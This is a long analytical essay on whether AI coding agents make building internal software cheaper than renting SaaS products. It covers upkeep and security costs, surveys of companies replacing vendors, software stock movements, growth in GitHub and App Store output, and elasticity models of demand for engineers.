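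None of these studies measured how many hours of work an internal tool needs each year. In *Has AI reopened the custom vs off-the-shelf software debate?*, Khamooshi (2026) considers what would follow if AI cut the time to fix defects by 20% to 40%, but that range is an assumption. Even if it is right, somebody still has to tell an agent when a manager has left or a spending limit has changed.

### Security flaws and exposed data

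Security is the easiest part of upkeep for offices to neglect, because an insecure form works as well as a secure one until somebody attacks it. Estimates of how often AI writes insecure code vary widely. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests. It also cites a scan of 7,703 GitHub files that their creators had attributed to AI. A detectable flaw appeared in 12.1% of the Python files, the highest rate of any language scanned. The difference in method probably explains much of the gap, since a test can target risky situations while a scan covers whatever code people happened to produce. Neither figure shows how often people make the same mistakes.

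How closely people supervise the agent seems to matter a lot for security. Narayanan and Kapoor cite data from open-source developers who volunteered to log their sessions with agents. Changes made by "vibe coding", which means asking for a program without checking the code, introduced vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of changes that people wrote alone. Because the developers were volunteers, the exact ratio may not apply elsewhere.

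The scripts that office workers ask chatbots for may be worse. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini the same prompts for three kinds of routine automation. Every script contained exploitable flaws, and nine of the 17 types of flaw appeared in code from all three chatbots. An AI, Claude Code, reviewed the scripts, so the count depends partly on its judgement. A flaw also matters less in a script that runs once on one laptop than in a form that the whole company uses.

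Newer agents still copy flaws from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 96 small web applications in folders that already held other applications. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of new ones that were both correct and secure fell by an average of 3.4%. In a second test, agents filled gaps in large C and C++ projects at 20 places where the original code had once had a serious memory flaw, and the share of secure results was 35.4% lower when similar code nearby was insecure. The researchers chose these places because they were dangerous, and the approval tool is more like the small web applications.

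When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A separate security review by an agent is therefore a cheap precaution, though it would have missed about three in ten of these flaws. Telling the agents to be careful about security as they wrote the code reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

Some of the worst leaks happen because somebody puts an internal tool on the public internet without a login. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" built with four popular tools, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* quotes a different account from *Wired*, in which more than 5,000 apps had virtually no security and around 40% exposed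 sensitive data. If the 40% refers to those 5,000, the number of apps that exposed sensitive data is closer to 2,000 than 5,000.

On either reading, about 1% or fewer of the 380,000 leaked company data. That share doesn't measure the risk for a typical internal tool, because many of the 380,000 may have been meant for the public, and tools behind a company login would not appear in the search. PPC Land (2026) reports that the leaked material included advertising purchase records, strategy documents and customers' contact details. RedAccess sells security services and benefits from the attention, but a missing login is easy to verify.

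### Tools that the IT department doesn't know about

An IT department can't add a login to a tool it doesn't know about. McKeon's *The build vs. buy shift* reports a late-2025 Retool survey of 817 people who build software at work. In the previous year, 60% had built something outside the IT department's oversight, and 25% had done so frequently. Retool sells a platform for building internal tools and drew many respondents from its own customers, so the share among all office workers is surely much lower.

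Their reasons are familiar from the old backlogs. Of the 488 who answered, 31% said they could build faster than IT, 25% said existing products didn't meet their needs, and 18% said the IT process was too slow. In the whole sample, 64% were senior managers or above. Just over half of those who built such tools had made internal apps or automated workflows, the kinds of tool that other people come to depend on.

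Staff have long done the same with spreadsheets, and banning the practice would bring back the queue. But a web form can hold passwords and change records in other systems, so a forgotten one is more dangerous than a forgotten spreadsheet. A light check would address the most obvious risks. It would require a list of tools with a named owner for each, a company login, and a review before a tool accesses customer or payment data. In the approval tool example, the time for this check is part of the 20 hours that AI did not reduce.

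### The approval tool over three years

Suppose the approval tool needs 30 hours of upkeep a year, at $100 an hour. Over *Y* years, the cost of ownership is

*C* = *B* + *wuY*

where *B* is the cost of the build, *w* the cost of an hour of work and *u* the hours of upkeep a year. Hosting and any tokens for upkeep would be extra.

| | Built by hand | Built with an agent | Agent also halves upkeep |
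|---|---|---|---|
| Build | $12,000 | $2,560 | $2,560 |
| Three years of upkeep | $9,000 | $9,000 | $4,500 |
| **Total** | **$21,000** | **$11,560** | **$7,060** |
| Saving | | 45% | 66% |

The agent cuts the build cost by 79% but the three-year cost by only 45%. The percentage saved shrinks the longer the office keeps the tool, falling to 35% after five years if upkeep stays at 30 hours. Upkeep's share of the three-year cost rises from 43% to 78%, although spending on it does not increase.

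Even if AI-written code is hard to maintain, upkeep would have to more than double, to about 61 hours a year, before the agent-built tool cost as much over three years as the handmade one. One serious data leak could cost far more than either tool.

Upkeep also determines which tools are worth having when building them costs almost nothing. The approval tool needs 30 hours of upkeep a year, so it has to save more than $3,000 of staff time a year to be worth keeping. At $60 an hour, as in the earlier example, that is 50 hours a year, or about two minutes a week for each of the 30 people in the office. Most useful tools would save that much. But a company that builds fifty of them, because each costs only $2,560 to build, takes on 1,500 hours of upkeep a year, which is most of a full-time job.

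## Are companies building tools they used to buy?

The office could also rent an approval product from a vendor. Suppose one costs $15 a month per seat, meaning per person with access. For 30 people that is $5,400 a year, or $16,200 over three years. Building is the cheaper choice when the cost of ownership is below the subscription:

*B* + *wuY* < 12*rNY*

The left side is the earlier formula for the cost of ownership. On the right, *r* is the monthly price of a seat and *N* is the number of seats. Rearranging gives the most upkeep the office can afford before it would do better to subscribe:

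*u* = (12*rN* − *B*/*Y*) / *w* hours a year.

The limit was 14 hours a year when the build cost $12,000, and it is about 45 hours at $2,560. The office expects to spend 30 hours, so using an agent changes the better choice from buying to building.

| | Built by hand | Built with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Most upkeep the office can afford | 14 hours a year | 45 hours a year |
| Time to recover the build cost, with 30 hours of upkeep a year | 5 years | 13 months |
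| Fewest seats at which building wins over three years | 39 | 22 |
| Monthly price per seat above which building wins over three years | $19.44 | $10.70 |

The vendor can respond by cutting its price. At $10 a seat, the subscription would cost $10,800 over three years, slightly less than the $11,560 for building and maintaining the tool. The office would then keep the subscription, but the vendor would lose a third of its revenue from this customer. Lower building costs can therefore reduce vendors' revenue even if no customers cancel.

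A company that expects AI to reduce its headcount, however, has one more reason to rent. If the office shrinks from 30 people to 20, the subscription falls to $10,800, while the cost of building stays about the same.

The comparison leaves out costs on both sides. It makes buying look a little too cheap because someone still has to settle the approval rules and connect the login for a rented product. But it also leaves out some costs of building, since the vendor's fee usually covers security fixes and support, and the vendor keeps maintaining its product when the office's developer leaves. The rule also assumes that building the tool lets the office cancel a subscription. If the approval feature comes bundled with accounting software that the office needs anyway, building a replacement saves no money.

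### What companies report

In two surveys, about a third of respondents said they had built something instead of paying for it. The surveys asked different people different questions, so their similar results are probably a coincidence.

Of the 817 builders in Retool's survey, 35% had already swapped at least one SaaS product for software they made themselves, and 78% planned to make more of their own tools in 2026. Many of them already used Retool's tool-building software, so the sample doesn't represent companies in general. McKeon also describes the 35% inconsistently, writing in one place that teams replaced a tool and in another that they replaced "functionality of at least one SaaS tool". A team that builds its own weekly sales report has replaced a function of its sales software, but it may still pay for every seat.

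The consultancy McKinsey ran a broader survey of 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 32% said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase, of a whole product or a single feature, because it could make the same thing in-house with coding agents. Only people whose organisations regularly used AI answered this question. If none of the other organisations had done so, the share among all respondents would be about 28%.

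Deciding not to buy software is different from cancelling it, since the organisation may have turned down a new product or an extra feature from an existing vendor. The answers also don't show whether the replacement was ever finished. Only about 20% of all respondents said their organisations were using coding agents at scale, so some organisations evidently chose to build while they were still trying agents out.

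"At least one" also includes companies that replaced a single product and still rent many others. The research firm Forrester describes customers struggling to manage hundreds of SaaS applications. Suppose each company rents 100 products of equal price and a third of companies replace one. A third of companies could then truthfully report replacing at least one product, but vendors would lose only about 0.3% of their revenue.

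Building instead of buying was most common among technology companies, at 41%, and least common in the public and social sector, at 17%. Nearly half of the companies that reported the largest profits from AI had done it, compared with 31% of the rest. But the high-profit group had only 92 respondents, and companies that are good at using AI may do more of everything with it. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, though its senior partner Lieven Van der Veken cautions in the report that companies should not build everything themselves.

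### Three companies that replaced software

ClickUp, which sells productivity software, is one of two customers in Retool's account of its survey. It looked at several AI products for its sales and marketing operations and found that none had the right connections to its other systems. It built six tools instead and cut its spending on automation software by $200,000 a year. At $100 an hour, that pays for 2,000 hours of work, or roughly one full-time developer for a year. At that rate, ClickUp's software costs fell overall only if the six tools need less developer time than that each year, and Retool gives no figure. Retool also credits the tools with saving hundreds of thousands of dollars in staff costs.

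Harmonic, whose product helps people find start-ups, was paying $20,000 a year for a tool with slow customer support. Its head of automation decided that rebuilding the tool in Retool would be quicker than waiting for support to answer. Harmonic now runs 33 internal apps. If each needed as much upkeep as the approval tool, maintaining them would take 990 hours a year and cost $99,000, about five times the price of the original subscription. But the other apps presumably save money too, and many may need less upkeep. Harmonic still depends on a vendor, since its apps run on Retool.

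Both companies kept their main business systems and replaced products they used alongside them with the new software. ClickUp connected its tools to Salesforce, which stores customer records, Zendesk, which handles customer support, and Snowflake, a data platform. Harmonic's apps also connect to Salesforce.

The payments company Klarna stopped using the personnel system Workday and Salesforce's customer-records software, but it built only some of the replacements itself. Reports in 2024 said it was replacing Salesforce and Workday with AI. Klarna confirmed to Mitchell (2024), in *Klarna Didn’t Replace Salesforce & Workday with AI*, that it had replaced Workday with Deel, another rented product. It replaced Salesforce's customer-records software with a mixture of other vendors' products and its own tools, and declined to name them. It kept Slack, the messaging service that Salesforce owns.

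Klarna did build something substantial. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained that the company had set out to bring scattered data together, using a Neo4j database among other technology, and that shutting down many SaaS products was a side effect. ITPro quotes him as saying, "We did not replace SaaS with an LLM" (a large language model). According to The Stack, Klarna then used language models to build an internal application around the database, so that employees could get answers by asking questions in ordinary language. Siemiatkowski did not expect other companies to follow.

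Neo4j, which supplied Klarna with a database and uses the figure in its marketing, reports that Klarna has retired more than 1,200 SaaS systems. The count doesn't separate systems that Klarna rebuilt from duplicates it switched off, which a company can do without writing any code.

Klarna had dropped both products by December 2024, two months before Anthropic previewed Claude Code. The case shows that a large company with strong engineers can leave a major vendor, but not how coding agents have affected the cost of leaving.

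### Which products are easiest to replace?

The break-even rule suggests that a product is vulnerable to replacement by an internal tool when it is cheap to build, needs little upkeep, and costs a lot for the few features a customer uses. Dashboards, approval forms and connectors that copy data from one system to another often fit this description.

Retool's figures for the kinds of SaaS product at risk of replacement roughly match. Workflow automations came first at 35%, followed by internal admin tools at 33% and reporting tools at 29%. Customer-records systems were at 25%, which is surprisingly high for software that is supposed to be hard to leave, but a ten-person company may keep little more than a list of contacts in one, and that is easy to rebuild.

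At a large company, a customer-records system is usually a system of record, meaning that everyone else relies on its version of the facts. Ehsan (2026), in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*, argues that companies will probably buy AI inside such systems because these systems already hold the data, the permissions and the history that auditors check. Coding is only a small part of the work of moving all of that to a new system. If coding makes up 30% of the cost of a $1 million replacement, making the coding 20 times faster only reduces the total to about $715,000.

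Some software has to follow rules that keep changing. When tax law changes, a payroll vendor can update its product once for thousands of customers. A company with its own payroll program has to notice the change, update the program and check the update itself, and it may owe a penalty if it gets it wrong.

Some companies in regulated industries also build their own tools. In McKinsey's survey, 39% of respondents among healthcare providers and payers had chosen to build instead of buying, as had 36% at banks and other financial institutions, but only 19% in insurance. The healthcare and insurance figures are imprecise because they come from 47 and 40 people. A hospital has to be careful with its patient records, but its rota tool or room-booking form may be no harder to replace than another organization's.

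Other products are valuable because of who else uses them. An agent could copy the software behind a purchasing network that connects a manufacturer to 2,000 suppliers, but the copy would have no suppliers on it.

These protections may weaken gradually. In *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It's Not Wrong*, Selland (2026) expects personal productivity software to lose customers first, because one person can decide to switch at little cost. He considers systems such as Salesforce and Workday safer for now, but likely to lose ground one workflow at a time. ClickUp fits that description, since it still has Salesforce but now does some of the work around it with its own tools.

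Vendors are trying to remain central to their customers' work. Salesforce has released a plug-in that lets its customers work with their sales data through ChatGPT, after similar links to Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. A customer's existing permissions and workflows carry over. The plug-in makes it easier to keep the records in Salesforce, but it also gives employees less reason to open Salesforce itself.

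### What vendors earn

Salesforce's revenue so far shows no sign that companies are cancelling major products in large numbers. For the quarter that ended on 31 October 2026, it reported revenue of $11.63 billion, 13% more than a year earlier, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) attributes $470 million of that revenue to Informatica, a data-management company that Salesforce bought. Without Informatica, revenue would have grown by 8% or 9%, close to the 9% growth that Salesforce (2025) reported for the same quarter a year before.

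Salesforce expected growth of 8% to 10% in the following quarter, below analysts' forecasts, and its shares fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, called the seats that customers buy for their employees "durable". He has an obvious interest in that view, but it is consistent with the revenue figures.

Revenue is a slow and imprecise measure of cancellations. A vendor can lose customers and still grow by raising prices or selling AI features to those who stay. Long contracts also delay any drop in revenue. Benioff told analysts that Salesforce had lengthened its contracts with customers of every size, and a company that builds a replacement with two years left on its contract still has to pay for those two years.

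Attrition, the share of revenue lost when customers leave or cut back, would be more informative. Salesforce's was around 8% in late 2025, according to an AI-written summary in MarketBeat's *Salesforce Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Customers leave for many reasons, such as a bankruptcy or a better offer from a rival, so even a rise in attrition wouldn't by itself show that they were building their own tools.

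Salesforce is also one of the vendors least likely to lose customers to tools built in-house. Its results are decent evidence that companies aren't abandoning their systems of record, but they provide very little evidence about a small vendor whose only product is an approvals form.

Ramp, whose platform companies use to manage their spending, has data on more vendors. *The death of SaaS has been greatly exaggerated* (Kharazian, 2026) examined contracts with more than 200 of them, including Salesforce, Adobe and HubSpot. Per-seat charges made up 65% to 75% of spending, flat fees 20% to 30%, and usage-based charges 4% to 6%. These shares had barely changed in a year.

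The title claims more than the data support. Kharazian was answering the claim that AI agents would force vendors to stop charging by the seat, and the evidence on that question is good. But a vendor can keep charging by the seat while its business shrinks. If every customer of a vendor that charges only by the seat gave up a third of its seats, all of the vendor's remaining revenue would still come from seats.

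Companies also appear to be spending on tools for building software. Ramp (2026) lists Lovable, Replit and Vercel, which sell services for making or running apps, among the vendors adding the most new customers in March 2026. Some of these customers may be replacing subscriptions, while others may be making things they would never have paid a vendor for.

### What investors feared

In 2026, the idea that AI would destroy the SaaS business became known as the "SaaSpocalypse", mainly because software companies' share prices fell. The S&P 500 index of software and services companies dropped by more than 26% between late January and its low in April (Sunil, 2026, *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*). A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so it can collapse before any customer has cancelled. That April, Advisor Perspectives (2026) noted that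 the threat was much more visible in investors' mood than in the companies' accounts.

Investors also had several worries at once. A steep fall in early February followed Anthropic's release of legal tools for its Cowork product, according to Lee and Salve (2026), in *Global software stocks extend losses amid fears over AI-led disruption*. Those tools were meant to do legal work, so they threatened vendors even if no customer wrote any software. Forrester lists four fears behind the selling:

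- AI agents would come to rely on other companies' services.
- Charging by the seat would become obsolete.
- Start-ups would use AI to copy complex products.
- Customers would tire of managing so many complicated applications.

Only the third worry is about cheaper code, and it is more about new competitors than about customers building their own tools. Sunil, by contrast, describes the SaaSpocalypse as the fear that companies would build their own applications. We can't tell how much each worry contributed to the fall in prices, so the fall is poor evidence of how many companies even investors expected to build their own tools.

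Prices then recovered, and on 6 October the index reached its highest level since November 2025. A widely followed fund of software shares gained 41% between 13 April and 12 October, though Ehsan notes that it was still slightly below its level a year earlier. Most of the recovery came early. By 3 June the fund's loss for the year had shrunk from 30% to less than 2% (Carew, 2026, *Software stocks bounce back*).

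Higher expected profits explain only part of the rebound in share prices. According to Sunil, analysts' forecast for the sector's 2026 earnings growth rose from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6% in October. That raises expected 2026 earnings by about 6% (1.206 ÷ 1.138), far less than share prices rose. The forecast and the fund cover somewhat different companies, and investors also care about later years, but Ehsan is probably right that investors were mostly paying more for similar earnings. If so, the rebound is no better evidence of whether customers are staying or leaving than the crash was.

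The recovery was also uneven. Shares in the security companies CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had more than doubled in price during 2026. Morningstar quotes an analyst who saw investors favouring security, monitoring and data infrastructure over other software. A company needs those products whether it builds its other tools or rents them. A market strategist cited by Sunil thinks the real test will come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could provide enough computing power to make AI coding a bigger threat to vendors.

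The largest figure in this debate is a forecast from Gartner (2026), which advises both buyers and sellers of technology. Gartner estimates that up to $234 billion of spending on business applications will be at risk between mid-2026 and 2030, equal to roughly 20% of spending on such applications sold as SaaS. Its announcement doesn't make clear whether this is a yearly amount or a total for the period. A total seems more likely, because a yearly amount would imply a market of almost $1.2 trillion in 2030.

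Gartner's forecast concerns what it calls agentic arbitrage, in which an AI agent completes a task across several systems so that people no longer need to open each one. It does not estimate how much software companies will build for themselves. If an agent collects purchase requests, checks the budget and records approvals, an office might need three seats in its accounting software instead of 30, without building a replacement. Gartner expects some of the money to go to new companies and some to established vendors that change their products. Channel Dive reports that Gartner also expects total software spending to grow by roughly 12% through 2030, so customers who spend less with one vendor may not spend less on software overall.

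## Is more software being made, and who makes it?

If an approval tool costs $2,560 to build instead of $12,000, a company can keep the savings or spend them on more tools. A large rise in the number of programs would mean that demand for software responds strongly to price, as it must for cheaper software to keep engineers busy.

Nobody counts internal tools directly, because they sit behind company logins, their code is private and no shop lists them. National accounts give only limited evidence. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports that own-account software, which firms make for their own use, fell from 14.0% of US software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025. But the Bureau of Economic Analysis values this software by what firms pay their developers, so the figure doesn't change if the same developers write twice as many tools. A rota tool that a ward manager makes with an AI agent may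 not be counted at all.

That leaves public code and app stores. Their software differs from companies' internal software, and people often make it for different reasons, so it is only an indirect guide to what happens inside companies.

### Public code projects

*The Customer Is the Builder*, which three researchers at the University of Utah published in October 2026, divides the argument that AI agents will reduce software vendors' sales into five steps. Agents become more capable, people build more software, more of that software competes with paid products, people adopt the alternatives, and customers buy less. Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. The researchers find strong evidence for the first two steps and mixed evidence on whether customers buy less.

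Their evidence on the second step comes mostly from GitHub, from the registries where programmers publish packages (reusable pieces of code), and from Hacker News, a discussion site where people use posts marked "Show HN" to present things they have made.

| Measure | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in pushes (uploads of code) on GitHub | 15% a year on average | 80% in the year to early 2026 |
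| Rise in GitHub developer accounts per quarter | 5.9 million in 2023–24 | 13.7 million in early 2026 |
| Show HN posts per month | 823 in early 2022 | 3,846 in the latest year |
| Yearly growth in new Python packages | 26% before ChatGPT, then 1% | 23% since agents |
| Yearly growth in new Rust packages | 39% before ChatGPT, then 19% | 123% since agents |

People created 67% more public repositories in the latest twelve months than in the previous twelve. Demirer and colleagues found that, from about the start of 2025, new repositories and merged pull requests rose well above their earlier trends.

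Some of these packages may be junk. As a partial check, the Utah researchers' analysis can be limited to new Python projects that had a second release within 90 days, which removes many abandoned experiments. Growth still picked up in this group, though a second release is weak evidence of quality. Python's 23% growth is also slightly slower than its growth before ChatGPT, so Rust is the clearer case of a boom.

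The link to agents is also weak. The researchers tested every month from August 2024 to August 2025 as the point when growth changed. The best fit for Python was the earliest month, half a year before the first preview of Claude Code, and the best fit for Rust was the latest. Both are at the ends of the range, so the true turning points may lie outside it.

Duplication of existing products is easier to see. The researchers chose 12 commercial products, including Photoshop, Notion and Trello, and searched for open-source alternatives. They found 575 that passed an automated screen, or about 48 per product, and a third of them were less than two years old. They treat 575 as an upper limit because nobody has checked all the matches. Few of the alternatives can have many users. In data from one Mac software installer, AppFlowy, an alternative to Notion, had only 2.4% as many installations as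 Notion. Bruno, an alternative to the developer tool Postman, had 54% as many as Postman, but Bruno is older than ChatGPT.

Duplicates are less of a problem inside companies, because each company's approval form may fit its own rules. Fifty public approval forms would mostly be wasted effort.

The paper's case study is the Craft suite, an open-source attempt to recreate 12 well-known programs, including Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD. In 12 days of public development, its makers and outside contributors produced 2.6 million lines of code, nearly five times the size of the old Bun code. At least 61% of the commits credited an AI tool. More than 2,000 outsiders reported problems or requested changes, so people were evidently trying it. But the project's own roadmaps describe nine of the programs as alpha versions and the other three as less developed than that. The roadmaps' median rating is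 50% ready for real work. A count of new repositories would include them as 12 new programs.

The researchers picked the suite because it was unusually fast and visible, so it shows what is possible rather than what is typical. The first author, Ripon Chandra Malo, declares no financial relationship with any company or project in the study, but he does make software in this field. The team used its own memory tool for coding agents during the analysis and excluded one of his projects from the search for alternatives. Neither looks like a serious conflict, and the paper openly reports the evidence against its own warning to vendors.

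Activity on GitHub has risen even faster since the table's data end. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reports record numbers of commits and pushes. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March, and that their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to over 40%. These figures imply that the total rose from about 108 million in March to as many as 275 million in September. It is very unlikely that the amount of useful software more than doubled in those six months. In Demirer and colleagues' study, developers made 65% more pull requests with agents but only 20% more releases, which is a better guide to how much of such a surge becomes software people can install.

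### New apps and their users

App stores are more informative in one respect, because they record whether anyone wanted the software. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that developers released about 600,000 new apps in Apple's App Store in 2025, 30% more than in 2024. In the first half of 2026 they released about 560,000, twice as many as in the same period of 2025, according to The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026). At that pace, the 2026 total would pass the 2016 record of 890,000 by mid-October.

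The count seems sound. For the first quarter of 2026, *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimate of 84% growth, and Digital Today (2026) reports 80% from a second firm, Appfigures. The trend on Android is less clear. Appfigures' data imply that Android launches more than doubled in the year to April, but Demirer and colleagues found only a modest recovery, from about 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000, still half the 2020 level. Google removes many apps from its store, which makes Android counts unreliable.

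Use has hardly grown. App Store downloads rose by 3% in 2025 and by 2% in the first half of 2026. Those totals include old apps and could hide a shift towards new ones, but Demirer and colleagues found no such shift. They counted the ratings that each month's new iPhone apps received in their first three months, and the downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions. The total did not rise with the number of launches in any of the three stores.

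The share of new iPhone apps with at least ten ratings after three months fell from about 21% to 14% during 2025. Launches would have had to grow by half to keep the number of such apps level. They grew by 30% over the whole year, and faster towards the end, so the number of apps that found even a small audience probably changed little.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps brought no large benefit to consumers, either as hits or as niche products that suit a few people well. This is probably right for most of the apps, but slightly overstated for iPhone apps. Most people never rate an app, and an app that eight choir members use every week would count as a failure. The researchers also can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people just can't find them among so many.

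Apple's income shows no boom either. Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple says mobile gaming headwinds held App Store performance flat* (2026) reports that Apple's finance chief described the App Store's performance from July to September 2026 as "similar to the prior year". He pointed to weakness in mobile games and to changes in the store's business terms in some countries, so this is poor evidence about new apps. Many new apps may also earn money from advertisements, and Apple gets no share of that money.

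A typical success is modest. The Star describes Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app. He spent seven weeks on a news reader that earned about $500, then about a week on a scrapbook app that earned about $3,000. Before AI tools, he would probably have made neither, and nobody would have hired an engineer to make them.

A new app competes with millions of others for people's attention, while an internal tool like the approval tool has its 30 users before it is built. Flat use in app stores is therefore weak evidence that extra internal tools go to waste. But counting users wouldn't show whether an internal tool is useful, because staff will use a bad tool if the finance department requires it.

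### Extra work at Anthropic

Surveys can capture work that public counts miss. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of Claude Code sessions. On average, respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, tests, small tools to speed up other tasks, and experiments that would have taken too long by hand.

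Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked about work that "no one would have done" without Claude, which is stricter than the headline suggests because it excludes tasks a colleague would have picked up. But respondents could only choose bands, such as 0–20% or 20–40%. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints, a respondent who meant zero was counted as 10%, and the true average could be anywhere from 17% to 37%.

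Respondents also said that they used Claude for 59% of their work and got 50% more done. Together, the answers suggest that about 16% of all their work (27% of 59%) would not otherwise have been done. If an engineer's output rose from 100 units to 150, such work would account for about 24 units, or roughly half of the increase. The other 26 units would be more of the work that the company already wanted, for which it might otherwise have hired people. This estimate is rough because it combines averages and treats shares of work as shares of output.

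An automated analysis of the session records classed 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as fixes for "papercuts", small annoyances that people usually leave alone. This shows that engineers used the agent for some low-priority jobs, but it doesn't confirm the 27%, because the category is narrower and a record of a task can't show whether somebody would have done it anyway.

Anthropic sells Claude, and its staff knew that their answers were not anonymous. About half of the respondents had answered a general post on the company's messaging system, which probably attracted the keenest users. Anthropic acknowledges these problems. The 27% figure also may not apply elsewhere, because a company that makes its own model can run it for less than customers pay, so its engineers may use it for jobs that wouldn't justify the token bill at an ordinary firm. However, today's models are much stronger than those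 of August 2025 and have probably made more such jobs possible.

The study is most useful as a description of what engineers do with spare capacity. They had a long list of small jobs they had been putting off, many of them internal tools. It is unclear how valuable those jobs were, as with the researcher's dashboards in METR's example.

### Builders who are not programmers

Accountants and nurses wrote small programs long before AI, mostly in spreadsheets. Agents could let them make web applications that connect to other systems. Kaufman argues in *Build* that companies no longer need developers with specific expertise, and notes that Retool's survey respondents included operations and finance teams.

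His examples are mostly of engineers working outside their specialty, such as a Python developer using another language or a database engineer building user interfaces. An engineer at Anthropic did the same, surprising the company's designers with a complex interface made with Claude. This reduces the need for a particular kind of engineer, but it doesn't show that a company can manage without engineers. Retool's survey covered only people who already build software.

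Anthropic's records show that its employees in non-technical jobs also used Claude Code. But 51.5% of their use was debugging, which included troubleshooting network problems, and 12.7% was data analysis. Much of this use replaced calls to the IT helpdesk rather than work by a developer. These employees also work at an AI company, where they can easily ask an expert for help.

The jump in GitHub accounts may be a sign of newcomers on a larger scale. GitHub gained an extra 13.7 million accounts in one quarter, far more than the number of people the software industry could have hired. However, the total includes students and people who sign up once and never return, and an account doesn't show its owner's occupation.

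Individual cases suggest that knowing the subject matters a great deal. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes a physicist who supervised an agent writing scientific software. The code passed its numerical tests, but the physicist noticed that one calculation was physically invalid. A programmer who didn't know the physics might have accepted it. The paper also describes a product team at the software company Lucid that built a tool for researching customer accounts. The team knew what it wanted from the tool, but it still took on a good deal of an engineer's work, dealing with code review, security, usage costs and uncertain upkeep.

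Job titles can hide this shift. At Harmonic, which runs 33 internal apps, a head of automation made the decision to build. Someone in that kind of job may spend most of the week making software and still not count as a software developer in official statistics. If many companies create such jobs, counts of developers will understate how many people they pay to make software.

### Work taken from engineers and work that is new

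Like the ward manager's rota tool, a tool an office worker makes with an agent takes work from engineers only if the company would otherwise have paid an engineer to make it.

Most software built in-house seems to be small. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports that, of the 13,338 respondents who described what they build in-house in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 77.3% made small scripts, 63.0% made internal tools for their team and only 18.6% were replacing paid vendors. Companies rarely hire anyone just to write a small script. But most of these respondents are developers, so the survey provides little evidence about what other staff would have asked a developer to do.

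Freelance marketplaces, where customers pay for small jobs one at a time, show signs of losing work. In the second quarter of 2026, Fiverr had 21.9% fewer active buyers and 15.5% less marketplace revenue than a year earlier. Buyers who stayed spent more each, so those who left probably had the smallest jobs, which are also the easiest to do with AI. Fiverr's management blamed AI for part of the decline. At its rival Upwork, active clients fell by only 4.1%. Both sites also sell design, writing and other services, so the loss of programming work could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

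New tools can also create work for engineers. Suppose a company's staff use agents to make 100 small tools in a year. Without agents, the company would have paid developers to make ten of them, at 120 hours each, and the other 90 would not exist. Developers lose 1,200 hours of work. If they then spend five hours on each of the 100 tools, connecting it to the company login and checking its security, they gain 500 hours of work, for a net loss of 700. They would break even at 12 hours per tool. If the company would have paid developers to make 30 of the tools, they would break even at 36 hours per tool.

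## When does cheaper software raise the demand for engineers?

Developers gain work overall if the number of tools people want grows faster than the hours needed for each tool shrink. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. If a 1% price cut leads customers to buy 1.5% more software, the elasticity is 1.5.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, connects elasticity to employment with a simple model. Suppose engineers' pay is the only cost of making software. If an engineer earns *w* a year and produces *A* units of software, each unit costs *w*/*A*. With an elasticity of *e* at every price, sales grow in proportion to *A*^*e*. Each engineer also produces more, so the number of engineers that employers need changes in proportion to

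*A*^*e* / *A* = *A*^(*e* − 1).

Suppose *A* doubles, which halves the price. If *e* is 0.5, customers buy 1.41 times as much software, and employers need 29% fewer engineers to make it. If *e* is 1, sales double and employment stays level. If *e* is 1.5, sales rise to 2.83 times their old level and employment rises by 41%. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas relates this last case to Jevons' paradox, in which more efficient steam engines made coal worth burning for so many new purposes that total coal use rose.

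Software prices usually cover more than engineers' pay. A SaaS subscription, for example, also pays for servers, sales staff and profit. If pay is a share *v* of the price, a 1% gain in *A* cuts the price by only *v*% and raises sales by *ev*%. Employment rises only if *e* is greater than 1/*v*. If pay is half the price, the elasticity has to exceed 2.

| Elasticity | Jobs when *A* doubles and pay is the whole price | Jobs when *A* doubles and pay is half the price |
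|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −42% |
| 1 | no change | −33% |
| 1.5 | +41% | −23% |
| 2 | +100% | −11% |
| 3 | +300% | +19% |

At an elasticity of 2, jobs fall by 11% rather than staying level because pay becomes a smaller part of the price as productivity rises. The other costs also limit how far the price can fall. Even if coding took no time, the price in the last column could only halve, so at an elasticity of 3 sales could grow at most eightfold. A large enough gain in productivity would therefore cut jobs at any elasticity.

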